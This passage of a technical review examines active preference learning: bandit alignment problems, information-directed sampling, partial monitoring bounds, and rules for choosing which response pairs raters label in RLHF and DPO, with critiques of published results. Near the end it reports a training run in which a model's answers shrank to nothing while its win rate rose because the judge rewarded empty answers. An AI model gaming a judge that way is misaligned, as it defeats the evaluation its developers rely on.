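They tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The professors charged no fee, but each question used a step that could have gone to a recommendation. The main competing methods followed fixed schedules. They spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps choosing at random between pulling arms and asking one professor, then kept to the conference that looked best.

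Active teacher selection earned the highest discounted reward. It picked the best conference about as often as the two longer schedules and roughly twice as often as random recommendation. It asked fewer questions at the start and kept asking occasionally until the end.

The comparison puts the fixed schedules at a disadvantage. With the discount factor of 0.99, the first 200 steps carry 87 per cent of the total weight, so little reward was left to gain by the time the longest schedule stopped exploring. The schedules also relied on the professor whose reliability was 0.01, which makes the answers barely better than coin flips. Freedman and colleagues also ran a version of their planner that could choose when to ask but not whom. It used the three conferences about equally and usually failed to find the best one. The results are therefore stronger evidence for choosing whom to ask than for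 choosing when.

In a second test, the arms were vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, with expected utilities of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. A symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test replaced the raters. Active teacher selection identified vaccine A as the best, but a baseline that chose arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average. Freedman and colleagues say this was probably because the baseline avoided the cost of testing.

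Testing lowers the reward mainly by using up a turn. The highest test fee is 0.31, while a randomly chosen arm is worth 6.08. With a discount factor of 0.99 again, knowing the best vaccine from the start would add about 142 to the total reward of random choice, and about 22 PCR tests would cancel that gain. This total doesn't include the final policy gap, which gives a trial that must also name the best vaccine at the end another reason to test.

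The planner also needs each rater's reliability, $k$. A developer can estimate relative reliabilities by asking every rater about the same pair, because $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ is proportional to $k$, where $P$ is the frequency of correct answers. A rater who is right 88 per cent of the time is twice as reliable as one who is right 73 per cent of the time. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues describe as accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25, so a nearly random rater could look moderately useful.

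### The bandit alignment problem

Jeon and Van Roy want a rule that needs no tree search. They generalize the hidden-utility bandit to a class of *bandit alignment problems*, then study one simple case in detail.

The case has $N$ arms. Pulling arm $a$ gives the outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and the outcome 0 otherwise. The person values outcome 1 from that arm at $\theta_a$ and outcome 0 at $1-\theta_a$, so the arm's expected reward is

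$$r_a = \phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a).$$

The agent sees the outcome but not the reward. For each arm $a$, it can also ask the person a question. The person answers "yes" with probability $\theta_a$, and the agent receives a reward of $-1$ for asking. Each $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ has a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$.

If $\phi_a = 0.9$, the arm is worth 0.74 when $\theta_a = 0.8$ and 0.26 when $\theta_a = 0.2$, so the person's answers matter a lot. If $\phi_a = 0.5$, the arm is worth 0.5 whatever the person prefers, so asking about it doesn't help. With 16 arms, the best one is worth about 0.80 on average and a randomly chosen one 0.50. Relative to the best arm, choosing at random loses about 0.30 per step and asking a question loses about 1.80.

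### Why fixed schedules lose

Jeon and Van Roy prove that asking at any fixed rate gives regret proportional to the number of steps $T$. Every arm is worth at least 0, so each question loses at least 1. If the agent asks one question every hundred steps, its regret is at least 10,000 after a million steps. The answers become less useful as the agent learns, but the loss from each question stays the same. Trying every action with some fixed probability also gives regret proportional to $T$.

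Jeon and Van Roy find the same linear growth for an agent that explores for a fixed period and then always takes the arm that looks best. However long the period, there is some chance that the wrong arm looks best at the end, and the agent then loses a little at every later step. They see the same pattern in current practice, where developers gather feedback without weighing its cost against later rewards and then deploy the model. Repeating the cycle at regular intervals brings back the losses that come from asking at a fixed rate.

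Their proof applies when the length of the exploration period does not depend on $T$. An agent that knows $T$ can do better. Suppose it tries each of 16 arms and 16 questions $m$ times and then commits to one arm. Exploration costs at most $48m$, because a question loses at most 2 and an arm at most 1. The errors in the estimated rewards shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and a standard bound puts the average loss after committing at no more than $5.3/\sqrt{m}$ per step. The total regret is then at most

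$$48m + \frac{5.3\,T}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

For a million steps, the best choice is $m \approx 1{,}400$, which limits regret to about 210,000, or 0.21 per step. As $T$ grows, the best $m$ grows too, and the bound increases as $T^{2/3}$. Asking first and acting later is therefore workable if the agent adjusts the length of the asking period to the time available.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a bandit problem in which the agent pulls an arm every round and can pay a fee to see the reward. When the number of rounds is known, the best plan is to pay in every round up to some point and then stop for good. If paying is not worthwhile in one round, it will not be worthwhile in the next, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have less time left to use an answer.

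That argument does not fully apply to the bandit alignment problem, where pulling an arm reveals something about $\phi_a$ even when the agent asks nothing. The agent may do best to pull arms first and then ask only about those whose $\phi_a$ turns out to be far from 0.5. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about environments with several states, where an agent can learn how the world works without penalty before it incurs the penalty for learning about rewards.

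### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Thompson sampling takes an action only if it is the best action under some hypothesis in the agent's belief. In the bandit alignment problem, asking a question always gives a reward of $-1$ and pulling an arm never gives less than 0, so an agent that uses Thompson sampling never asks.

Pulling arms teaches the agent about $\phi_a$ but nothing about $\theta_a$, so its belief about $\theta_a$ still has mean 0.5. Every arm's expected reward therefore stays at exactly 0.5. With 16 arms, the agent loses about 0.30 per step however long it runs. Jeon and Van Roy also claim that it chooses all arms equally often, but this is false for three or more arms. An arm with $\phi_a$ near 0.5 is almost certain to be worth about 0.5, so it is rarely the best, and the agent learns to avoid it. The arms it prefers have the same expected reward, though, so regret still grows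 linearly.

Optimism fails for the same reason. It adds a bonus to actions whose reward is uncertain, but the agent knows exactly what reward it gets for asking a question, so asking gets no bonus. Krueger and colleagues had already made this point about both methods. They also note that an agent looking only one answer ahead stops asking too soon, for the reason given in the earlier worked example.

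In their own remedy, the agent estimates how many more questions it would take to change its decision. It asks people when that many questions would cost less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 steps and fees of 2 and 50, this rule was never quite the best, but its performance suffered less than its rivals' as the fee changed.

### The information ratio

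*Information-directed sampling* gives questions credit for what they reveal. Let $\Delta_t$ be the regret that the agent expects in step $t$, and let $g_t$ be the information that it expects to gain, measured as the average fall in the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its belief about $\phi$ and $\theta$. The *information ratio* is

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}.$$

At each step, the agent chooses its action at random, with the probabilities that minimise this ratio. It never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

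Suppose the arm that looks best has an expected reward of 0.80, while the true best arm, whichever it is, has an expected reward of 0.90. Pulling the favourite has an expected regret of 0.1 and, after many pulls, reveals almost nothing new. A question has an expected regret of 1.9 and yields information $g$. If the agent asks with probability $q$, the ratio is

$$\frac{(0.1 + 1.8q)^2}{g\,q},$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.1/1.8$, or one question in 18 steps. If the favourite's expected reward later rises to 0.89, the best rate falls to one question in 189 steps. The agent asks less as it has less to gain, without anyone setting a schedule.

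A low ratio keeps total regret low because the agent can learn only a limited amount. The proof has three steps:

1. By the definition of the ratio, $\Delta_t = \sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t}$.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $\sum_t \Delta_t \le \sqrt{\sum_t \Gamma_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_t g_t}$.
3. The information gains add up to the total information that the history contains about $\phi$ and $\theta$, which we can call $G_T$.

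After averaging over possible histories, this gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t]}\;\sqrt{G_T}.$$

The inequality holds for any algorithm, and information-directed sampling makes each $\Gamma_t$ as small as it can. Jeon and Van Roy prove that $G_T$ is at most $|A|\ln(4T)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, counting both arms and questions. They also prove that the sum of the expected ratios is at most $33\sqrt{|A|\,T^3}$. Together these give

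$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;\big(|A|\,T\big)^{3/4}.$$

Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step falls towards zero.

### How much the bound guarantees

All rewards in this problem lie between $-1$ and 1, so an agent's regret can't exceed 2 per step. With 16 arms and 16 questions, the published regret bound exceeds this trivial limit until $T$ reaches about 1.1 billion steps, and it exceeds the regret of choosing arms at random until about four trillion steps.

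Part of the reason is a loose step in the proof. To bound the information ratio, Jeon and Van Roy analyse a modified form of Thompson sampling. It draws an arm in the usual way, then asks about that arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and pulls it otherwise. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio, so its ratio can't be higher. For $\varepsilon$ up to one half, their argument shows that the ratios add up to at most

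$$\frac{|A|\,T}{\varepsilon} + 32\,\varepsilon^2T^2.$$

The paper sets $\varepsilon = \sqrt{|A|/T}$, but the expression is smallest at $\varepsilon = (|A|/64T)^{1/3}$, which makes the final bound $\sqrt{6\ln(4T)}\;|A|^{5/6}\,T^{2/3}$. The table compares both choices of $\varepsilon$ with trying every action $m$ times and then committing.

| Guarantee, for 16 arms and 16 questions | Steps needed to beat the trivial limit of 2 per step | Steps needed to beat random arms |
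|---|---|---|
| Published bound | 1.1 billion | 4 trillion |
| Same proof with the best $\varepsilon$ | 600,000 | 290 million |
| Equal testing, then committing, with $m$ adjusted to $T$ | 1,100 | 320,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. They do not show that information-directed sampling is better than simpler methods, because the proof is about the modified Thompson sampling, which therefore has the same guarantee. Thompson sampling's failure is thus easy to repair in this problem if the agent knows $T$, since it only has to ask at a low rate that it sets according to $T$.

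The evidence for better performance comes from a simulation with 16 arms, averaged over 10 random instances. Jeon and Van Roy compared information-directed sampling with agents that first explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps, enough to try each action 100 or 500 times. Exploring added about 1.05 to regret per step on average, so these agents had a regret of roughly 3,400 or 17,000 before they began to exploit. Their regret then continued to grow linearly, because in some instances they had settled on the wrong arm. The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as the square root of time, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that its true rate is $\sqrt{|A|\,T}$.

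In the simulation, information-directed sampling beat two fixed schedules, neither of them tuned to the length of the run. The simulation did not include any form of Thompson sampling, or any rule that uses the answers so far to decide when to stop.

The method's formula also causes two weaknesses. The ratio does not depend on how many steps remain, so the agent may ask a question in the last step, when the answer is useless. An agent that maximised the value of information would not do this. Since all questions cost the same, the ratio is lowest for the question with the most informative answer, usually the one the agent has asked least often. The agent therefore spreads its questions over all the arms, including clearly poor ones. Counting only information about which arm is best would avoid this.

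### When every question is also an action

These problems are harder when the agent must give up more reward to tell two good actions apart. Suppose two arms differ in value by 0.01 and the agent has a million steps. Telling them apart takes about 10,000 observations. If each observation requires a separate question that reduces the agent's total reward by 1, the agent loses about 10,000 by asking, as much as it would lose by always using the worse arm. In an ordinary bandit, the agent learns by pulling the arms themselves, and each pull of the worse arm loses only 0.01, so it loses less than 100 over all 10,000 observations.

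With separate questions, the worst case for a horizon of $T$ is a difference between arms of about $T^{-1/3}$, which makes regret of order $T^{2/3}$ unavoidable. In an ordinary bandit, the worst-case regret is only of order $\sqrt{T}$. Jeon and Van Roy's conjecture cannot hold for every arrangement of arms, but it can still be true because it concerns the average over randomly drawn arms, where differences of the most harmful size are rare.

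*Partial monitoring* is the general theory of problems in which an action's reward and the feedback from it can differ. In a textbook case, a seller can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but can't sell it afterward. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proves that every such problem with finitely many actions and linear rewards falls into one of four classes. Worst-case regret is zero if one action is always best. It is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the agent can compare the actions that might be best by using actions with little regret, and of order $T^{2/3}$ if it can compare them only by using actions with substantial regret. If the agent cannot compare them at all, regret is linear in $T$.

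*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) shows that information-directed sampling achieves nearly the best possible rate in all four classes, whereas optimism and Thompson sampling do not. This is a stronger argument for the method than the bound for the bandit alignment problem, because the same rule works in every class and doesn't need the class as an input. The theorem does not directly cover Jeon and Van Roy's problem, where the reward is a product of two unknowns, $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$. If the agent already knew each $\phi_a$, the reward would be linear in $\theta_a$ and the theorem would apply.

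The contextual dueling bandit is one of the easier problems. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) proves that dueling bandits with yes-or-no answers are in the $\sqrt{T}$ class. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) shows that linear dueling bandits still meet the condition for that class when rewards can change from round to round. In a dueling bandit, showing two responses is both the action and the question. As the learner becomes more certain, it shows responses that are nearly as good as the best, so the regret from each comparison falls towards zero. Thompson sampling works here because it never has to ask a question that it knows is a bad action.

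The dueling bandit fits comparisons from live users, because each comparison gives the user something useful while informing the developer. It fits comparisons by paid raters less well, because each one has a fee that does not shrink as the responses improve. The developer must then decide again whether to ask, unless the number of labels is already fixed. If it is, the developer can still use Thompson sampling to choose which responses to compare.

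*Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) considers a bandit with $K$ arms in which the agent pays $c$ for each reward it observes. If an adversary can choose the rewards and there are $d$ unrelated contexts, the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is at least of order $(cKd)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. An eightfold increase in the price of asking therefore only doubles this lower bound, because the best response to a higher price is to ask less often.

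## Choosing which comparison to show a rater

A developer who has decided to ask a rater for feedback must also choose a prompt and two responses to show. Most methods sample several responses to each prompt, score every possible pair with a formula, and send the highest-scoring pairs to raters. The formulas are based on different ideas of what makes a comparison worth labeling, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether any of them beats picking pairs at random.

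### Close calls and unfamiliar comparisons

A long-standing rule in active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data, is to ask about the case whose outcome is hardest to predict. For preference queries, this is the pair with a predicted win rate closest to 0.5, where the entropy of the rater's answer is highest. But a model can predict 0.5 either because raters are split or because it hasn't learned which responses they prefer. If raters are split, another answer gives the model almost no new information.

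Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, formality and accuracy, with estimated weights $\hat\theta = (0, 2)$. For a pair of responses, let $z$ be the difference between their features, so that the predicted reward difference is $z^\top\hat\theta$. The developer summarises its past comparisons in a data matrix,

$$M = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top,$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted win rate in comparison $s$. The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ gives less weight to one-sided contests, which usually end as expected and so reveal little. The epistemic uncertainty about a pair's reward difference is then $u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}$, which is approximately the standard error of the prediction. Let $M$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, so that the developer knows much more about formality than about accuracy. It can ask about two responses that differ only in formality or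 two that differ only in accuracy.

| | Formality pair | Accuracy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference $z$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Predicted reward difference | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted win rate | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Entropy of the answer | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Epistemic uncertainty $u$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An entropy rule picks the formality pair. Each past formality comparison added at most 0.25 to the matrix entry, so an entry of 100 represents at least 400 answers. Those answers already show that raters hardly care about formality, and one more would raise the entry only to 100.25. An epistemic rule ranks pairs by $u$ and picks the accuracy pair. The developer can guess which response will win, but one answer would still raise that pair's entry from 1 to about 1.1 and give about 40 times as much information about the weights as another formality answer.

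Ranking by $u$ alone favours unusual responses, including garbled text that no useful policy would produce, because doubling a feature difference doubles $u$.

### Estimating uncertainty in a large model

The formula for $u$ needs a manageable number of features and a reward that is linear in them. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) get both by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model. The rest of the model turns each response into a vector, and the reward is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the vector has 2,000 entries, the data matrix has four million, which is small enough to update after each batch of labels. In practice they also drop the factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ so they don't have to recompute the matrix whenever the weights change.

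The features stay fixed throughout, which can hide gaps in what the model has learned. If the language model gives a correct answer and a subtly wrong one nearly the same vector, $u$ is close to zero and the rule never selects that pair to show a rater.

The formula also works for nonlinear rewards if the gradient of the predicted reward replaces the feature vector, since a small change in a network's weights changes the predicted reward by the gradient multiplied by the change. The gradient and the feature vector are identical when only a linear last layer is trainable. Two algorithms from 2025 use this method. Neural-ADB uses the gradients of a separate neural reward model, while ActiveDPO uses those of the language model itself, through the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each response. The number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of weights, so with billions of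 weights the developer has to compress the gradients or use only a small part of the network.

A developer can estimate epistemic uncertainty without a matrix by training an ensemble of small networks, or heads, on top of one frozen language model and measuring how much their predictions disagree. If five heads predict reward differences of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, raters are probably split. If they predict 3, 2, 0, −2 and −3, the average is the same, but the heads have not learned the reward difference. Liu and colleagues tie each head to its own initial weights so that the heads do not all learn the same function. The heads still cannot disagree about a distinction that the frozen model does not represent.

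Heads can also disagree about the overall level of a prompt's scores, which comparisons leave undetermined and which doesn't affect the predicted win rate. Three heads might score two responses at 3 and 2, 5 and 4, and 7 and 6, but they all predict a difference of 1 and a win rate of 0.73. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compute an interval for each response separately, as the average score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and then combine the ends of the two intervals. With a multiple of one, these three heads would give a win rate anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99, and a rule that selects pairs with wide intervals could request a label for a comparison on which the heads already agree. Measuring the spread of the score differences instead, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

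### Optimal design and the rare prompt

Statisticians have long used design criteria to decide which measurements to make. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $u$. In the example, asking about accuracy is better by both criteria.

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) selected prompts actively, but it chose only one of the two responses by rule and drew the other at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response almost always loses to a well-chosen one, so the rater's answer provides little information. Their method, active preference optimisation (APO), chooses the prompt and both responses together, showing the rater the combination with the largest $u$.

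They give an artificial example to show why the choice of prompts matters. There are $N$ prompts, each with the same two possible responses, $a$ and $a'$. The feature difference between $a$ and $a'$ is $(1, 0)$ for $N-1$ ordinary prompts and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for one rare prompt. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which makes $a$ better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. A developer who labels $T$ random prompts, with $T$ far below $N$, will probably never see the rare one. The developer then learns only that $a$ wins on ordinary prompts, and the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights predict that $a$ loses on the rare prompt, so the policy gives the wrong response there.

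With $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, this happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. For 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability is at least 98 per cent and the loss on the rare prompt is 9.2. The gap stays constant as labels are added, until the developer happens to draw that prompt.

APO avoids the mistake almost immediately. The features are available before labelling starts, and after one label on an ordinary prompt, the rare prompt has the largest $u$. With one label on each kind of prompt, both favouring $a$, the best-fitting weights equal the true ones.

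The gap is constant because the loss is measured on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only 0.0009, so the example does not show that choosing prompts at random produces a poor policy on average. It does give a reason to look for rare prompts where a bad answer would do serious harm, such as questions about a medical emergency.

In the version published in 2025, Das and colleagues also prove a limit on selection rules in general. When the possible responses form a $d$-dimensional hypercube, the worst-case gap after $T$ labels is at least of order $d/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the gap, or reaching the same gap with twice as many model weights, therefore takes four times as many labels. APO achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on how predictable the raters are.

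That constant can be very large. In the 2024 version it is $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the highest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. If every comparison is evenly matched, $\kappa$ is 4, but a reward difference of 10 raises it to about 22,000. In the rare-prompt example with 10,000 prompts, $\sqrt\kappa$ is about 10,000. The guarantee is then too weak to be useful for any budget smaller than the number of prompts, although APO solves the example with two labels.

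Das and colleagues tested APO with GPT-2 on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the rater. A reward model trained on 5 per cent of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40 per cent chosen at random. They then trained one policy with a reward model from 10 per cent of the pairs, chosen by APO, and another with the best reward model from random pairs. The APO policy won 60 per cent of comparisons with the other policy.

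It won by the same margin when they used the Gemma-2B model and dialogue prompts from Anthropic, with 2,000 labels for each method. But they had deliberately filled that test's training pool with near ties (4,500 of 8,000 pairs), and they say random sampling is likely to do badly on such a mixture.

### Width and location

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the standard design criteria are based on how wide each confidence interval is and ignore where it lies. The developer already knows which response is better when a wide interval is entirely above zero, but not when a narrow interval includes zero.

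Their greedy rule combines the two. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$c\,u(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $c$ is the number of standard errors on each side of the interval. This is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. In the example, the formality pair scores $0.1c$ and the accuracy pair scores $c - 2$. With 95 per cent intervals, $c$ is about 2 and the rule picks the formality pair, as the entropy rule does. With 99 per cent intervals, $c$ is about 2.6 and it picks the accuracy pair. Zhao and Jun's own theory uses wider intervals, with a multiplier above 5 in this case, which also favours the accuracy pair.

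The greedy rule can save many labels. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a reward difference of $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a difference of 1. Finding the better response takes a constant number of answers for each easy pair and a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the hard one. A rule based on width divides its questions almost equally among all the pairs, so it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers. The greedy rule drops each easy pair once the better response is clear, so it needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the width-based rule needs about 50 times as many answers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

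This saving assumes the developer wants to predict the winner of every pair. The hard pair takes the most labels, but a policy that gets it wrong loses only $\varepsilon$, so a developer who wants a small final policy gap may do better to leave its winner undetermined. Zhao and Jun, however, argue that a reward model should rank all the responses correctly, not just identify the best one.

A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of reward differences. If two responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better one a probability of 0.73 when their rewards differ by 1 and 0.95 when they differ by 3. So the width of the accuracy pair's interval still matters once the developer knows which response is better.

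If the developer only had to choose the better response in each pair, neither question in the example would have much value of information. Even if the rater preferred the less accurate response, the estimated difference would fall only from 2 to about 1.3, and the developer would make the same choice. Asking about formality could change the choice, but it would raise expected reward by only about 0.0025 per use.

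Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on recorded human preferences from Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained a linear reward model on frozen Gemma features, using batches of 50 labels, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, an entropy-style rule, APO and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving, while the entropy-style rule started slowly and caught up.

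They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The greedy rule generally did best, but its gain over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero. They did not train a policy and leave open how much a better reward model improves the final language model.

### Thompson sampling of both responses

Design criteria treat good and bad responses as equally suitable for a query, whereas Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be best. *Double Thompson sampling* uses Thompson sampling to pick each response in the pair, repeating the second draw until the two differ. With an ensemble, each draw means picking a head at random. If three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being best under the current belief, the rater sees the first two together about 71 per cent of the time.

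Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this rule to language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) and found that it reached good performance with far fewer queries. Their system learned only a reward model, which it used to pick the best of the responses generated by a fixed policy. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the design with a one-billion-parameter model, performance stopped improving once the reward model converged, because the policy produced no better responses to choose from.

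Their own algorithm, SEA (for Sample-Efficient Alignment), updates the policy as well. In each round it samples several responses from the current policy and picks one by Thompson sampling. It then chooses the other response according to one of two objectives:

- If the raters are live users, it draws again from the belief, so that both responses are likely to be good.
- If the raters are paid, it takes the response for which the heads disagree most about the outcome of the comparison.

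The policy then trains on the rater's answer, along with extra comparisons that randomly chosen heads label without a rater.

Liu and colleagues compared these objectives with a rule that picks the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during training, and the uncertainty rule showed the worst. But when they measured the policy that training produced, SEA's version for paid raters improved fastest, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy gets a smaller update when the two responses are similarly good.

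The main experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task, with a reward model as the rater. SEA beat training on random pairs from the current policy at every size, and it reached the same win rates with a fifth to a half of the queries. Part of this advantage came from training on extra labels from SEA's own heads. At the smallest size, SEA without these labels still beat training on random pairs, so selection helped on its own.

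An earlier rule, active preference learning (APL), did less well. It scores pairs using the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. APL clearly beat random selection at one billion parameters, but the two performed almost equally at 6.9 billion.

### Pairs with a large predicted gap

Melikidze and colleagues start from the *delta learning hypothesis*, that the difference in quality between two training responses matters more than how good either one is. They propose two rules for choosing pairs with a large difference. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* pairs the best response under one draw from the belief with the worst under another. *DeltaUCB* chooses the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's interval to the bottom of the other's.

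A comparison that is good for training the policy can be a poor one for learning the raters' reward function. Labels are more reliable when the two responses differ more in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 55 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. But close comparisons are more informative about the reward itself, because the information in a label scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. This factor is over five times as large at a difference of 0.2 as at 3.

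To compare selection rules, Melikidze and colleagues generated responses to about 60,000 prompts with 30 open models from 12 families. Each rule chose one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model rated the responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, first for the DPO-trained model, averaged over four benchmarks, and then for the reward model, on a reward-model benchmark.

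| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain of the DPO policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
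| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The uncertainty rule and double Thompson sampling produced worse DPO policies than random pairs did. According to Melikidze and colleagues, double Thompson sampling found good responses but often compared two strong answers, which gave the policy little to learn from. With either gap-seeking rule, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones, hence the claim that one-sixth of the labels can be enough. Reward models improved more gradually, needing about 40,000 labels to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

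More than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's advantage over random pairs comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where it gained 0.259 and random pairs gained 0.077. On grade-school mathematics, the gains were 0.055 and 0.024, respectively.

The method in the last row of the table challenges active selection because it uses no labels. It always treats the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and it produced the best DPO policy. However, the resulting data trained a poor reward model, and the policy's advantage largely disappeared under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The gap-seeking rules stayed among the best under both.

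### The comparison with random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came to a much less favourable conclusion. It studied online DPO, in which a judge model labels pairs of the current policy's own responses, and compared random pairs with those chosen by a two-stage form of APL. This method first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implicit reward.

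Their formula estimates the entropy as the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over sampled responses. This quantity is a sum over the words of a response, so without a correction for length it favours prompts that call for long answers. Entropy can also be high because a prompt, such as a request for a poem, has many good answers whatever the raters prefer.

The experiments compared random pairs with selected pairs in 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with the same labelling budget and three runs for each method. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and judges ranging from DeBERTa, a small reward model, to GPT-5. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate against the starting policy in 17 of the 27 combinations. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 55 per cent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49 per cent after training on selected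 ones, so selection left it no better than before training. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without.

A second measure, the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, showed when training had damaged a model. The clearest case for selection was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Its accuracy hardly changed with selected pairs, but with random pairs it fell by an average of 9.6 points under a safety-focused judge called Beaver and 12.4 points under DeBERTa.

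Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. For the Beaver judge, the reported spread is consistent with two normal runs and one that collapsed, losing about 30 points. In one such collapse, the model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70 per cent because the judge rewarded empty answers for being harmless.

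Selecting pairs did not consistently protect models from losses. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Across all 27 combinations, random pairs led to average losses of more than 9 points in six, and selected pairs did so in three. The difference may reflect a real stabilizing effect, but with three runs per combination, a few unlucky runs could also explain it.

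Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one selection rule and two datasets, and that much larger models might behave differently. Their result at 7 billion parameters agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, who had also found that APL's advantage faded as models grew.

### What could explain the conflict

The two 2026 studies drew responses from very different pools. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of widely varying ability, while Oh and colleagues used a single policy at a given moment. If quality within a pool is normally distributed, the best and worst of 30 responses are about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for a random pair. Mixing strong and weak models also increases the standard deviation. A selection rule can therefore find much larger quality gaps in the mixed pool than among several answers from one model.

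Both studies tested rules that select pairs with large gaps, but they measured the gaps differently. The version of APL that Oh and colleagues used measures them with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a gap of zero and the second stage cannot rank them. Later, a large gap means that the policy already strongly favours one of the responses. DPO scales its update by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. This factor is 0.5 when $m = 0$ but only 0.05 when $m = 3$, so if the judge agrees with the policy, training on the selected pair changes the policy very little. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead measures gaps with a separate ensemble and uses the pairs to train a new policy, for which every implicit gap starts at zero.

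Some of the improvement in *ActiveUltraFeedback* may also come from imitating stronger models. Its pool includes models much larger than the one being trained, and gap-seeking rules tend to pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. DPO then makes the strong answer more likely. The success of the Qwen pairing, which uses no judgements, supports this explanation. In online DPO, by contrast, the policy learns only from its own answers.

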